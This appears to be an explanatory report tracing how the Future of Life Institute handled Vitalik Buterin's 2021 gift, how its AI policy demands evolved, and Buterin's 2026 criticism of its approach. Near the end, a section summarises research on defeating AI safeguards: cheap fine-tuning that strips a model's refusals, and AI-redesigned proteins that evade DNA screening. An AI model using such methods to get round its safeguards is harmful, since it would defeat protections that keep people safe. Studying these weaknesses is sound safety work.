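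The loss on sales was about 18% of the contributions, far less than the automated-exchange example would suggest. If FLI sold all the tokens in 2021 and the whole loss came from them, it recovered about $547 million, fairly close to Buterin's figure of about $500 million. But the public summary combines all sales into one number, so some of the loss may have come from other assets FLI bought with the proceeds.

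### How $537 million became $11.6 million

By the end of 2022 nearly all of it had left FLI's balance sheet. The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position*, published with a statement of its income and spending, allow the same kind of reconciliation. FLI received $4.4 million in donations, interest and dividends, spent $379.0 million and lost $150.8 million on investments:

$537.06m + $4.38m − $379.04m − $150.83m ≈ $11.6m

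Grants to charitable organisations made up $372.7 million of the spending. FLI's own programmes and administration cost only $6.3 million, so its own campaigning used little of the half a billion dollars.

The investment loss was 28% of what FLI had at the start of the year. The tax return lists $90.0 million of it as a loss on sales. The remaining $60.8 million, by subtraction, was a fall in the value of assets FLI had not sold. Shares and cryptocurrencies both fell in 2022, and the statements do not separate FLI's losses on each. FLI had nearly left crypto by December, when it held $28,400 in digital assets. Over the two years, its losses on sales and investments came to about $274 million, or 41% of the contributions it booked in 2021.

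| Year | Contributions | Interest and dividends | Gain or loss on assets | Spending, including grants | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 2021 | 670.5 | 2.6 | −122.3 | 16.1 | 537.1 |
| 2022 | 0.0 | 4.4 | −150.8 | 379.0 | 11.6 |
| 2023 | 4.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 16.3 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 21.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 17.4 | 5.1 |

The amounts are rounded and in millions of dollars. The 2021 loss is slightly smaller here than the loss on sales because it includes the small gain on unsold assets.

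### Who received the $372.7 million

At least half of the grants went to organisations that FLI's leaders ran. The largest known recipient was the Lightcone Foundation, a Nevada charity founded in 2022 and separate from Lightcone Commons, the grant round to which Tallinn has promised money. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile on a site for fundraisers, lists FLI grants of $162,587,667 to set up the Lightcone Foundation and $25,025,000 to "establish and fund" the Future of Life Foundation, another related charity.

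Kindora dates both grants to 2025, which is wrong. Siviq, a site that republishes US tax returns, has Lightcone's first return, for 2022, and it shows contributions of exactly $162,587,667, all from related organisations. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, records contributions of exactly $25,025,000 to the Future of Life Foundation in the same year. The two grants add up to $187.6 million, which leaves $185.1 million:

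$372.7m − $162.6m − $25.0m = $185.1m

The public grant lists do not account for most of that remainder. The other grants that Kindora lists under its mistaken year total less than $20 million, and several of them belong to later years. Some or all of the missing money may have gone abroad. Lightcone's return lists a related grantmaker in Geneva, Future of Life Institute Europe, and an American charity's public return can show foreign grants by region without naming the recipients, as FLI's 2024 return, also republished by Siviq, does. A large transfer to Geneva could therefore explain the gap, but so could other foreign grants.

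Lightcone held money rather than operating as a working charity. It had no employees, and two-thirds of what it received in 2022 came as publicly traded securities. At the end of that year it held $147.7 million, nearly all in securities, hedge funds and stakes in private companies, with $100 in cash. Its only grant was $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, where it had opened a donor-advised fund. Lightcone does not have to name the later recipients of that $10 million on its own tax return.

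All four of Lightcone's directors also sat on FLI's five-member board: Max Tegmark, FLI's president; his wife, Mihaela Chita-Tegmark; Anthony Aguirre, the executive director; and Tallinn. Much of the $372.7 million was Buterin's money moving between accounts controlled by the same people, rather than gifts to outside campaign groups.

The structure has at least one legal advantage. With one very large donor, FLI might have failed the test of broad support and become a private foundation, which would have to pay the 20% tax on lobbying. By 2022 it was instead a "supporting organisation" of the Future of Life Foundation, a status that does not require broad support. FLI may have had other reasons for the arrangement, but the returns contain no explanation.

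### The $21.1 million of contributions in 2024

The contributions that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has since reported look puzzling given its description of its fundraising. On an earlier version of its *Finances* page, FLI listed $85,000 in 2024 income from "individual and new donors" and said its endowment had covered the rest of its spending. Its tax return for that year shows contributions of $21,136,620, about 250 times as much.

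The return lists $21,050,000 in contributions from organisations related to FLI and $86,620 from everyone else, which is close to the $85,000 on the web page. The Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2024 show that the $21,050,000 arrived as investments, not cash. FLI then sold investments for $18.6 million during the year to pay its costs.

FLI gave its reserves to related charities in 2022. When some of the money came back, its accountants recorded it as a contribution, because each charity keeps its own books and a transfer between them is a grant for one and income for the other. FLI's web page describes the group's finances as a whole, so the same transfer appears there as a withdrawal from the endowment. Both descriptions are correct, but someone who added up FLI's contributions over several years would count part of Buterin's gift twice.

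The public part of the 2024 return does not name the related organisation that sent the money. It was probably Lightcone, which the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 list as the source of $45,197,838 that year. All other contributions in 2025 totalled $36,821, and the auditors noted that one donor had supplied 99% of FLI's revenue.

The pattern goes back to 2023, when FLI's accounts show a transfer of $4,250,000 in investments. InfluenceWatch, a site that profiles advocacy groups, repeats FLI's statement that its income that year was $624,714, which is exactly the year's contributions minus the transfer. At the end of 2023, FLI had only $1.2 million in net assets, less than a month's spending. Judged on its own accounts, it was nearly broke, but a foundation run by most of FLI's directors had held $147.7 million a year earlier.

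### The terms of the gift

FLI calls Buterin's gift unconditional. On the current version of its *Finances* page, it says that part of the money serves as an endowment and that Buterin, its "largest donor by far", has "no formal or informal role in our decision-making". It also says that no donor, past or present, influences its positions except Tallinn, who has a vote as a director.

The accounts support the first of these claims. American charities must separate money that a donor has restricted to a certain purpose or period from money they can use freely. Intellispect, another site that publishes tax data, shows that FLI classed all of its $537.1 million at the end of 2021 as free of donor restrictions. A charity may also class a restricted gift as unrestricted if it meets the donor's terms in the same year, but FLI could hardly have used this exception for money it had not yet spent.

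Lightcone, by contrast, classed its $147.7 million as donor-restricted. The restriction may not have come from Buterin, since Lightcone's money came from related organisations, and its stated purpose was to support the Future of Life Foundation's mission. Lightcone's 2025 payment of about €38.46 million back to FLI was again an unrestricted donation, according to the German Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), FLI's entry in Germany's public register of lobbyists.

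Buterin does not appear to have had a formal role either. He is not listed among the directors, officers and highly paid staff in any of FLI's returns from 2014 to 2024, nor among Lightcone's directors in 2022. He therefore had no vote on what either organisation did with the money. When he objected to FLI's political approach in 2026, he could criticise it publicly but not take back the gift.

FLI's 2025 accounts make it appear to depend almost completely on one donor, Lightcone. Such dependence would normally make FLI likely to anticipate its donor's wishes, but if Lightcone's board has stayed much the same since 2022, FLI's directors would mainly have been anticipating their own. FLI could still hope for a second gift from Buterin, but he could not threaten to withhold next year's budget.

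### What outsiders can check

Anyone can use Ethereum's public ledger to trace the tokens that left Buterin's address, including the ones he destroyed. Tokens are harder to trace once they enter a large exchange, because the exchange pools customers' assets and records their trades privately. FLI's tax returns give only the combined result of its sales, so an outsider can't work out the price of each sale or tell whether FLI was skilful or lucky.

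FLI's public returns do not name Buterin as the source of the $670.5 million, although FLI has named him on its website. A German legislator who looked up FLI's 2025 income in the lobby register would see only Lightcone's name, and would need to know what happened in 2022 to connect the money with a crypto fortune. The register has improved in one respect since the German Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023), which carried a notice that FLI had withheld some information.

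FLI's accounts and tax returns would not show informal influence, such as whether Buterin had telephoned a director to suggest a policy, and FLI's denial is not independent evidence that no such call took place. His public complaints in 2026 are somewhat better evidence against such influence, since a donor who could change FLI's course with a private call would have had less reason to object in public.

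## The institute's policies before and after the gift

If Buterin had privately steered FLI, its demands should have moved towards his own views after May 2021. Its demands did change, from safety checks on AI products to a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. But many of the later demands are stronger versions of positions FLI took when it had little money. The sharpest change came in March 2023, nearly two years after the gift and four months after ChatGPT appeared.

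### What FLI asked for before the gift

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded FLI and is now its executive director, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, was "clearly decades away" when the institute began. He remembered the subject as "pleasantly abstract". FLI circulated an open letter on AI safety at a conference in Puerto Rico in 2015, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk later signed it. Musk gave $10 million for research, and FLI's first round of grants awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. At that stage FLI wanted more research and was not campaigning for AI laws.

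In 2017 FLI moved on to voluntary rules with the Asilomar principles, guidelines from a conference in California. More than 1,500 AI and robotics researchers signed them, along with over 3,500 other people. The principles already dealt with the subject of FLI's later campaigns. Developers were to cooperate so that competition did not lead them to cut corners on safety, and systems able to improve themselves were to be under strict control.

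FLI first campaigned for binding law on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. It released a short film about them, *Slaughterbots*, in 2017, and in 2018 it drafted a letter calling for laws against lethal autonomous weapons. Musk and the founders of the AI company DeepMind signed the letter.

By 2020 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted binding law for civilian AI too. The European Commission had published a white paper, an early outline of what became the EU AI Act. FLI's *Additional Comments on the "White Paper"* (2020) urged the Commission not to weaken its plans under pressure from AI companies. It asked for several tiers of risk instead of just high and low, and for assessments that counted harm to society.

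Most of the detail concerned products that keep learning after they are sold. One of FLI's examples was a cleaning robot that adapts to each customer's office. A regulator can test the robot before it goes on the market, but once thousands of robots have learned different behaviors, the original results may no longer apply to any of them. FLI proposed that makers monitor such products and resubmit them for assessment at intervals chosen by officials. If each copy had developed separately, the maker could have a random sample audited.

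FLI also wanted to narrow a legal defence. Under EU product law at the time, a maker could escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when the product went on sale. FLI argued that anyone who sells a self-learning product knows it may develop in unforeseen ways, so the maker should not be able to use this defence. It accepted a few exceptions, such as when a customer negligently cuts the product off from safety updates.

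FLI spent a total of $468,809 in 2020, according to ProPublica, and evidently did not need a cryptocurrency fortune to support rules that AI companies would dislike.

### From the gift to the call for a pause

For about eighteen months after the gift, FLI mostly expanded its existing work. In July 2021 it announced a $25 million grant programme with Buterin's money, and later that year it released a second *Slaughterbots* film. It also hired policy staff and worked on the EU AI Act, which the Commission had proposed that April. FLI argued that the law should cover general-purpose systems as well as AI built for one risky use, and the final Act does. FLI deserves some credit for this because it raised the issue early, but ChatGPT's release during the negotiations gave legislators separate reasons to cover general-purpose systems.

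OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and eight days later FLI published its open letter calling for a pause of at least six months. FLI asked companies to make the pause verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree. It also wanted a dedicated regulator, independent audits, tracking of large computing clusters and liability for harm caused by AI.

Aguirre, posting as aaguirre on the Effective Altruism Forum, later said that the call was prompted by an "out-of-control race" to train ever larger systems without reasonable assurances of safety, not by any particular capability. He thought the pause should last until someone could show that the risk had gone, so the demand was open-ended, with six months as a minimum.

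Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote a paper the letter cited, objected that the letter's priorities and its narrative about AI benefited "the supporters of FLI". She thought the letter ignored harms AI was already causing. Her complaint about priorities was reasonable, but a pause had no obvious financial benefit for Buterin, and FLI had worried about competition between developers since 2017.

### Bills, bans and advertisements

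The Future of Life Institute (FLI) shifted its focus from open letters to specific laws. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) describes SB 1047 as the centre of its American work that year. The Californian bill would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and to be able to shut the models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. FLI also ran a Campaign to Ban Deepfakes with partners including ControlAI, Encode and the National Organization for Women. The campaign sought to make everyone in the deepfake "supply chain" liable. FLI credits the coalition with helping both SB 1047 and FLI's side in the Senate debates on whether federal law should override state AI laws.

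The Future of Life Institute tailored its case to the Trump administration when it made recommendations for the 2025 AI Action Plan. According to the institute's *Our work* page, the recommendations' aims include protecting the presidency from a loss of control over AI, keeping AI free from "ideological or social agendas" and protecting American workers. The page also promotes *Keep the Future Human*, an essay in which Aguirre argues for closing "the gates" to AGI and superintelligence. He proposes caps on the computing power used for AI, regulators' approval before companies build the most capable systems (in effect, licensing), and strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was not careless.

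In October 2025 FLI published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do so safely and controllably. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon. In a poll released with the statement, 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was provably safe and controllable.

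FLI organised *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) the following March. Its five principles are keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power, protecting human experience, preserving human liberty and holding AI companies accountable. Its specific demands are tougher than these principles suggest, and include a ban on superintelligence until it is proven safe, compulsory safety tests before the release of consumer AI systems, and criminal liability for executives responsible for catastrophic or prohibited harms. According to Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), an endorsing group's petition page, the organisers asked for help making it "the largest public campaign on AI in history". More than a million people had signed by September.

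The demands on either side of the gift can be set out by subject:

| Subject | Before May 2021 | After May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Laws against lethal ones (2018) | An international treaty (2024, 2026) |
| Liability | Makers pay for harm from self-learning products (2020) | Whole deepfake supply chain liable (2024); criminal liability for executives (2026) |
| Safety checks | Repeat assessments of self-learning products (2020) | Compulsory tests before release of consumer systems (2026) |
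| Most advanced AI | Voluntary cooperation to avoid unsafe races (2017) | Six-month pause (2023); ban on superintelligence until safe (2025) |

In the first three rows, FLI asks for more of something it already wanted. The last row shows a move to a different kind of measure, from a voluntary principle to a ban. The table leaves out a change in how FLI presents its case, which was most visible in its advertising.

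In February 2026 FLI launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign that began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) described it as an $8 million "blitz" against AI. But FLI's own announcement, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026), said it "could spend up to $8 million" and quoted Aguirre's description of the campaign as pro-human rather than anti-tech.

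The advertisements praise the workers who built America. The announcement focuses on lost jobs and children's use of chatbots, and does not mention human extinction. A month later, Governor Ron DeSantis told Florida's agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. FLI was now paying more attention to the present-day harms that Mitchell had accused it of neglecting, though it still called for a ban on superintelligence.

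FLI also kept campaigning on two issues it had raised at or soon after Asilomar. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. That month its policy director, Mark Brakel, said people must press AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.

### Where the money went

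FLI spent an average of about $1.9 million a year from 2015 to 2020. Its spending was nine times that average in 2024, at $17.4 million, and 25 times in 2025, at $46.2 million. The usual comparison is with 2020 alone, which gives a hundredfold rise by 2025, but FLI spent unusually little that year, $0.47 million. Its spending in 2022 was much higher than in any of these years, but most of it was grants, at least half of which went to related charities.

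The growth was not steady either. Apart from 2022, FLI's spending hardly changed between 2021 and 2024, then nearly tripled in one year. On an earlier version of its finances page, the Future of Life Institute gave its 2024 spending as approximate percentages, which allow a comparison with the 2025 accounts:

| Category | 2024 | Share | 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | $8.5m | 49% | $26.7m | 58% |
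| Staff | $3.5m | 20% | $5.0m | 11% |
| Contractors and professional fees | $2.3m | 13% | $6.5m | 14% |
| Media and outreach | $1.9m | 11% | $5.8m | 13% |
| Events and travel | $0.9m | 5% | $1.7m | 4% |
| Office and other | $0.3m | 2% | $0.5m | 1% |

FLI spent three times as much on media and outreach in 2025 as in 2024, but their share of the budget barely rose. Grants accounted for nearly two-thirds of the total increase in spending. FLI turned to mass advertising in 2026, when a single campaign had a larger budget than all its media and outreach spending in 2025. Some campaigning also falls under other lines of the table, since contractors can make films and grantees can run petitions.

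FLI's 2024 annual report puts that year's spending on policy research, outreach and advocacy at $5.3 million. Only part of that can have been lobbying in the legal sense, because the law limits how much charities can lobby. FLI paid less than $200,000 in wages in 2021. The 2024 report names 22 staff besides Aguirre, and by 2026 FLI had more than 35.

### Grants to other advocacy groups

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is also a donor, so it can influence its grantees in the same ways that other funders can influence the groups they support. It lists six grants as highlights of 2024, totaling about $4.2 million. The largest were $1.85 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose aims include shaping policy, and $1.5 million to the Federation of American Scientists for work on AI and global risks such as nuclear war. The Elders, a group of former world leaders,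 received $294,160 for a project on long-term leadership, and Tarbell, which funds journalists, received $150,000 for reporting on harms from AI.

Encode, which organises young people to press for AI regulation, received $250,000 for general support. It also partnered with FLI on the deepfakes campaign, though it may well have held the same views without the money.

The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* page gives no amounts in its summaries. The grants include support for a European fellowship that starts people on careers in AI policy, a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project, films and online videos about AI risk, and a reporting project called "Unmasking AI", over which FLI says it has no editorial control. One grant went to Organized Intelligence, a faith-informed initiative in Utah that later endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The description of the family project's host matches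 the Institute for Family Studies, which also endorsed the declaration.

This overlap makes the coalition look slightly less spontaneous. Either selection or anticipation could explain it. But the declaration's site shows the logos of about forty organisations besides FLI. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the campaign group Public Citizen, none of which appears among the recipients of the grants highlighted for 2024. AI may threaten union members' jobs, so unions had reason to sign without a grant.

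Most of the $26.7 million that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) granted in 2025 is hard to trace. Its audited accounts for that year do not itemise the recipients, and Manifund counted only $7 million in FLI grants to others. Some of the difference may be transfers to related charities, as in 2022.

### FLI's reasons for going to the public

FLI's main argument is that voluntary promises have failed. Sixteen technology companies announced safety commitments before an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and Brakel responded that "goodwill alone is not sufficient". Later that year FLI published its first AI Safety Index, in which independent experts graded six companies. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said nothing the companies were doing gave a quantitative guarantee of safety. FLI blamed competition for profit, which it said would lead companies to cut corners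 without supervision.

The veto of SB 1047 was another reason. FLI believed that unions, AI experts and voters of both parties supported the bill, and it still failed. FLI concluded that governing AI would take persistent work "across multiple fronts". If expert advice to legislators had not been enough, pressure from voters was an obvious thing to try next.

In announcing the 2026 campaign, Hardin also said that technology companies' political committees were spending heavily on that year's elections and that the views of ordinary Americans were missing from the debate. FLI presented its advertisements as a response. Two days after the midterms, Kleinman (2026) declared in *Statement* that the "pro-human movement is winning" and said voters had embraced candidates who promised to regulate AI. The statement named no candidates, in keeping with the rules for charities.

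FLI also cites urgency. When it published the superintelligence statement, Aguirre said the technology might arrive in as little as one or two years. A decade earlier, he had thought even AGI was decades away. Someone whose forecast shortened that much would probably ask for stronger measures no matter who paid his salary.

These are an advocacy group's public explanations of its own conduct, so they deserve some suspicion, but they fit the order of events. FLI appealed to companies in 2023, concentrated its American work on a bill in 2024, and took its case to voters in 2026 after the bill failed. None of the reasons involves the gift, although FLI could hardly have acted on them at this scale without it.

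### New capacity, ChatGPT or donor control

The money increased FLI's reach. An $8 million campaign would have used up more than four years of its average pre-gift budget, and a group without paid staff could not have followed bills in several states while attending weapons conferences in Vienna and Freetown. But greater capacity does not explain why FLI's demands grew stronger. Open letters cost little, and FLI had already published several on a small budget, so it could have called for a pause in 2023 without Buterin's money.

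The money made FLI's advertising campaign possible, but it doesn't explain the timing either. FLI could have afforded television advertisements by the end of 2021, yet it waited more than four years, so something else must have persuaded it to run them.

Changed circumstances fit the timing better than the gift does. FLI called for a pause days after GPT-4 appeared, and its demands grew as AI improved. Bengio's positions followed a similar path, though he was a university professor who did not need Buterin's money to keep his post. He signed the Asilomar principles in 2017, endorsed the six-month pause at a press conference in 2023, and signed the superintelligence statement in 2025. FLI later helped fund his nonprofit, LawZero, but LawZero was founded two years after he backed the pause.

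People responded to ChatGPT differently, though. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had also signed the Asilomar principles but rejected the pause. Most groups that set up in Washington in 2023 asked for less than FLI did. FLI's leaders must have judged the news for themselves, and their prior concern about races between developers probably made a pause attractive to them.

Donor control is the weakest of the three explanations, at least for Buterin. He had no formal power over FLI, and a ban enforced by governments fits poorly with his preference for decentralised technology. FLI's move away from his views is also evidence against anticipation, since an institute hoping for a second gift would have had reason to seek his approval.

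Other donors are harder to rule out. Musk, FLI's first large donor, signed the 2023 letter and founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year. But FLI included xAI in the safety index in 2024, which would have been odd if it had wanted to protect him. Tallinn is a director and past donor, but he was on the board before and after the gift, so his presence alone cannot explain the change.

FLI has also revised its description of who makes policy. It said on the earlier version of its finances page that the board and internal teams decided its positions. It now says that its teams develop them and the board checks that they fit the institute's mission. The newer wording gives directors a smaller role, but they still have considerable power over a position if they can reject it.

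The gift may also have changed FLI's stance by making it less dependent on other donors. A group that must raise money each year might avoid calling for a pause, because many wealthy people in technology would dislike it. FLI says the gift helps it to pursue its mission "without compromise". If so, Buterin's money could have made FLI more radical even though he never asked for that, and the result would look the same as sincere conviction. The cautious tone of the 2020 EU submission is consistent with this, but AI was much less capable in 2020, which could also explain the tone.

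### What the timing can and cannot show

The eighteen months between the gift and ChatGPT are the most informative part of the record, because FLI had the money but had not yet experienced the shock of ChatGPT's release. During that time it paid for research, weapons advocacy and European lobbying, but did not call for a pause. This suggests that wealth alone was not enough to change its demands. The evidence is limited, because eighteen months is a short time to hire staff and plan campaigns, and FLI may have been preparing for more ambitious work.

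FLI already had the money when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so the dates cannot separate the effects of the two. A proper test would need a second FLI, with the same directors and history, that never received the tokens.

Without Buterin's gift, FLI might still have raised more money from other donors, because AI safety became a much more popular cause after 2022 and the institute had already published the Asilomar principles. Subtracting its old $1.9 million budget from the $46.2 million of 2025 therefore probably overstates how much of FLI's present reach comes from Buterin. Another donor might also have wanted annual reports, a seat on the board or a milder letter, and there is no way to tell what policies FLI would then have called for.

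## Why Buterin distanced himself from the institute's approach

Buterin thinks advanced AI could destroy humanity, but he has disagreed with FLI for years about how to prevent it. He set out the disagreement in a long post on X on 13 March 2026, almost five years after his gift. He opened by complaining that people often brought up the gift and connected him with FLI's policy actions. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* reproduces these opening lines. Most of his objections follow from views he had been publishing since 2023.

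### Defence first: Buterin's views from 2023 to 2025

In November 2023, eight months after FLI called for a pause, Buterin published the essay "My techno-optimism". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had just issued a manifesto that treated almost any attempt to slow technology as harmful. Buterin agreed that technology had done enormous good and that delaying it usually leads to more deaths. He made an exception for AI because it might become a new kind of mind that overtakes people, and a bad enough outcome would leave no one alive to learn from the mistake. Within days, Roberts (2023) recommended him to *Fortune*'s business readers in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*.

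Buterin's own programme was d/acc. The name plays on "e/acc", the slogan of people who want to accelerate technology in general, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He observes that technologies differ in whether they help attackers or defenders more. In his example from geography, people on an island that is hard to invade are more likely to value freedom and trade, whereas people on the Mongolian steppe had to conquer or be conquered. Cheap air filters would work a little like the sea around the island, because people who can protect themselves from a new virus have less need of a powerful authority and less reason to accept its controls.

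Buterin wanted to speed up four kinds of defence: physical resilience, protection against disease, computer security, and tools that help people recognise false information. He also cited his Twitter polls, where most respondents in all nine comparisons preferred a ten-year delay in highly advanced AI to a monopoly by one company, government or international body. His followers are hardly a representative sample, but the polls show that he thought the choice between delay and monopoly mattered. He was willing to consider delay, and he worried about who would be in charge.

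One objection to d/acc is that air filters and secure chips take many years to spread, while superintelligence might arrive much sooner. Buterin responded in January 2025 in "d/acc: one year later", where he considered two kinds of law.

Buterin preferred liability, mainly for users, because the user decides what an AI system does. He thought this would encourage tools that extend human abilities rather than systems that act on their own. He also suggested making the owners of equipment liable if poor security let an AI take it over, which would give every power company and hospital a reason to improve its defences. FLI has concentrated on makers, and liability for makers weighs most heavily on those who publish open-weight models, because they cannot control how others use the models.

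If liability proved too weak, Buterin would accept a much more drastic measure, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that needed new digital signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one without military ties. If any body refused to sign, the hardware would stop. The same signatures would work for every device, so, as Bitcoinist reported, nobody could practically authorise one machine without authorising the rest.

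If the cut fell evenly, a training run that now takes 100 days would take 1,000 days at one end of his range, with 10% of the hardware, and 10,000 days, or about 27 years, at the other, with 1%. Either cut would make the largest runs impractical while the limit lasted. The design would also stop a government from exempting its own army's machines, at least if they used the controlled chips. But it would give each of the three bodies a veto over the world's industrial AI, and Buterin conceded that persuading chip makers and rival governments to adopt it would take hard work.

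In July 2025 Buterin replied to *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one of its two endings, a misaligned AI kills humanity with biological weapons around 2030. Buterin accepted that the danger was real, but objected that the leading AI's powers grow enormously in the story while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argued that a world whose AI can design such weapons should also have AI that helps people detect new pathogens, make vaccines and secure their computers. If he is right, people outside the leading company also need capable AI, which is a reason to keep open-weight models available.

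Buterin's argument is weakest where attack and defence move at different speeds. An attacker needs only one pathogen that works, but defenders need filters in millions of buildings, and better AI does not install them. A fast enough AI could act before the filters are in place. His proposed limit on computing would address this problem by giving slow physical defences time to catch up.

In "Balance of Power", published in December 2025, Buterin argued that people need governments, businesses and mass movements to get things done, but have good reason to fear any of them that grows too strong. Large organisations used to lose some of their advantage as staff changed jobs and rivals copied their products, but proprietary software lets a company sell access to a technology without revealing how it works. Buterin suggested policies that would force knowledge to spread, such as higher taxes on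 more closed products. He also asked founders to plan how their projects would avoid becoming dominant. By then he was already uneasy about any plan, however well meant, that relied on concentrating power.

### The post of 13 March 2026

Buterin said he had expected FLI to spend the money on the work in a roadmap it had shown him. The roadmap covered biological, nuclear and AI risks, as well as peace and "pro-epistemics", by which he meant helping people find the truth when others are trying to mislead them. He had also expected FLI to get far less for the tokens than it did.

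FLI then turned to cultural and political action. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*, Buterin said FLI's reason was that progress towards AGI had changed circumstances since 2021 and that it had to counter large AI companies' lobbying funds. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s AI Strategy* (2026) adds that he had told FLI several times that his view differed before he said so publicly.

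Buterin's description of the change is about half right. FLI was campaigning for binding laws on autonomous weapons and AI products before he gave it anything, but its mass advertising was new, having begun only a month before his post. FLI also still supported work on other risks, making a large grant in 2024 for work that included nuclear war. But a donor who saw a plan in 2021 for research on several dangers could reasonably be surprised by television advertisements about AI in Iowa.

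Buterin worried mainly that "large-scale coordinated political action with big money pools" can have unintended results. He wrote that it can provoke a backlash, and that it can solve a problem in a way that is "both authoritarian and fragile" even if nobody meant it to. His example was biological safety, where he said FLI's main approach was to put guards into AI models and biosynthesis machines, which make genetic material to order, so that they refuse to produce anything dangerous. He thought people could get around such guards in many ways, and that a movement relying on them would be drawn towards banning open-source AI, and then towards helping one "good-guy" company dominate the world. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes this passage at the greatest length.

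He also objected that regulations often exempt national security organisations, which can themselves be the source of the danger. MEXC reports that he cited leaks from government laboratories as an example.

Buterin also warned that AI safety would lose the world's trust if people came to associate it with the ambitions of one company or country, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin explains $500M SHIB donation, distances himself from AI safety lobbying* (2026). In related remarks on X, he used Anthropic as an example. According to BitcoinEthereumNews' *Vitalik calls out double standards in AI safety regulation dilemma*, Anthropic had won praise for refusing to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It had also dropped a promise to halt training if its safety measures fell behind, and complained that competitors were learning from Claude's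 outputs. Critics, especially in China, replied that Claude had itself learned from other people's work on the internet. Buterin feared that safety would become hard to distinguish from the belief that "our company/our country deserves to run the world".

### Do large campaigns backfire?

AI-risk advocacy has made enemies. David Sacks's attack on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and the Pentagon's slogan against effective altruism were both aimed at donor-funded advocacy, and Sacks cited the size of the donations as part of his case. A small research institute would have been a less attractive target.

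But opposition alone does not show that a campaign backfired. That would require evidence that the law or public opinion ended up further from the campaign's goal than it would have been otherwise. AI companies had reasons to oppose costly rules whether or not FLI bought advertisements. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, more than a year before FLI's mass campaign began, so the veto cannot have been a reaction to it. Buterin also said only that such campaigns can "easily" go wrong, which is consistent with one failure or with several successes.

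The objection is stronger when it is about who else can use the tactic. If a rich donor's money helps win one election or vote, an AI company can copy the method with a larger budget. Secure open-source software does not have this problem, because more people are safer when a rival copies it. FLI answers that the companies were already spending heavily, so its own restraint would not have kept money out of the debate.

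### Safeguards in models and machines

Buterin is largely right that people can remove a model's safeguards. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues spent less than 20 cents to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, giving it a little extra training on just ten harmful examples. The model then complied with almost any harmful request. OpenAI could at least monitor its customers and refuse such training, but nobody can do that for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

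Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the original training data, so that an attacker has less to recover. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts related to biological threats out of a fairly small model's training data. The model resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, far more than it takes to undo ordinary refusals. But it could still use dangerous information included in a prompt, so filtering would not stop an attacker who already had the right documents.

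The evidence on biosynthesis is more mixed. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for sequences that resemble known toxins and pathogens, and this safeguard turned out to be both easier to evade and easier to repair than people had assumed. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere reported in *Science* that they had used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar, and that screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work.

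A leaky safeguard can still be worth having. Suppose refusals by AI models stop 80% of would-be attackers, and DNA screening stops 95% of those who remain. If the two failures are independent, only 1% get through:

0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01

In practice, someone skilled enough to beat one safeguard is more likely to beat the other, so the true figure would be higher. The attackers who get through would also be the most capable ones. Buterin objected to "putting all your eggs" into this strategy, but he did not call screening useless. His filters and early detection would complement screening well by helping against the attackers it misses.

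### Exemptions for security agencies

Many laws do have the gap he describes. The EU AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. There is also some historical support for his view of government laboratories. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat.

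Legislators can write narrower exemptions, though. One American bill would bar the military from using autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement, but would let the Secretary of War waive this for up to a year at a time in extraordinary circumstances. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons seems to have no such waiver, so it would bind the military more firmly.

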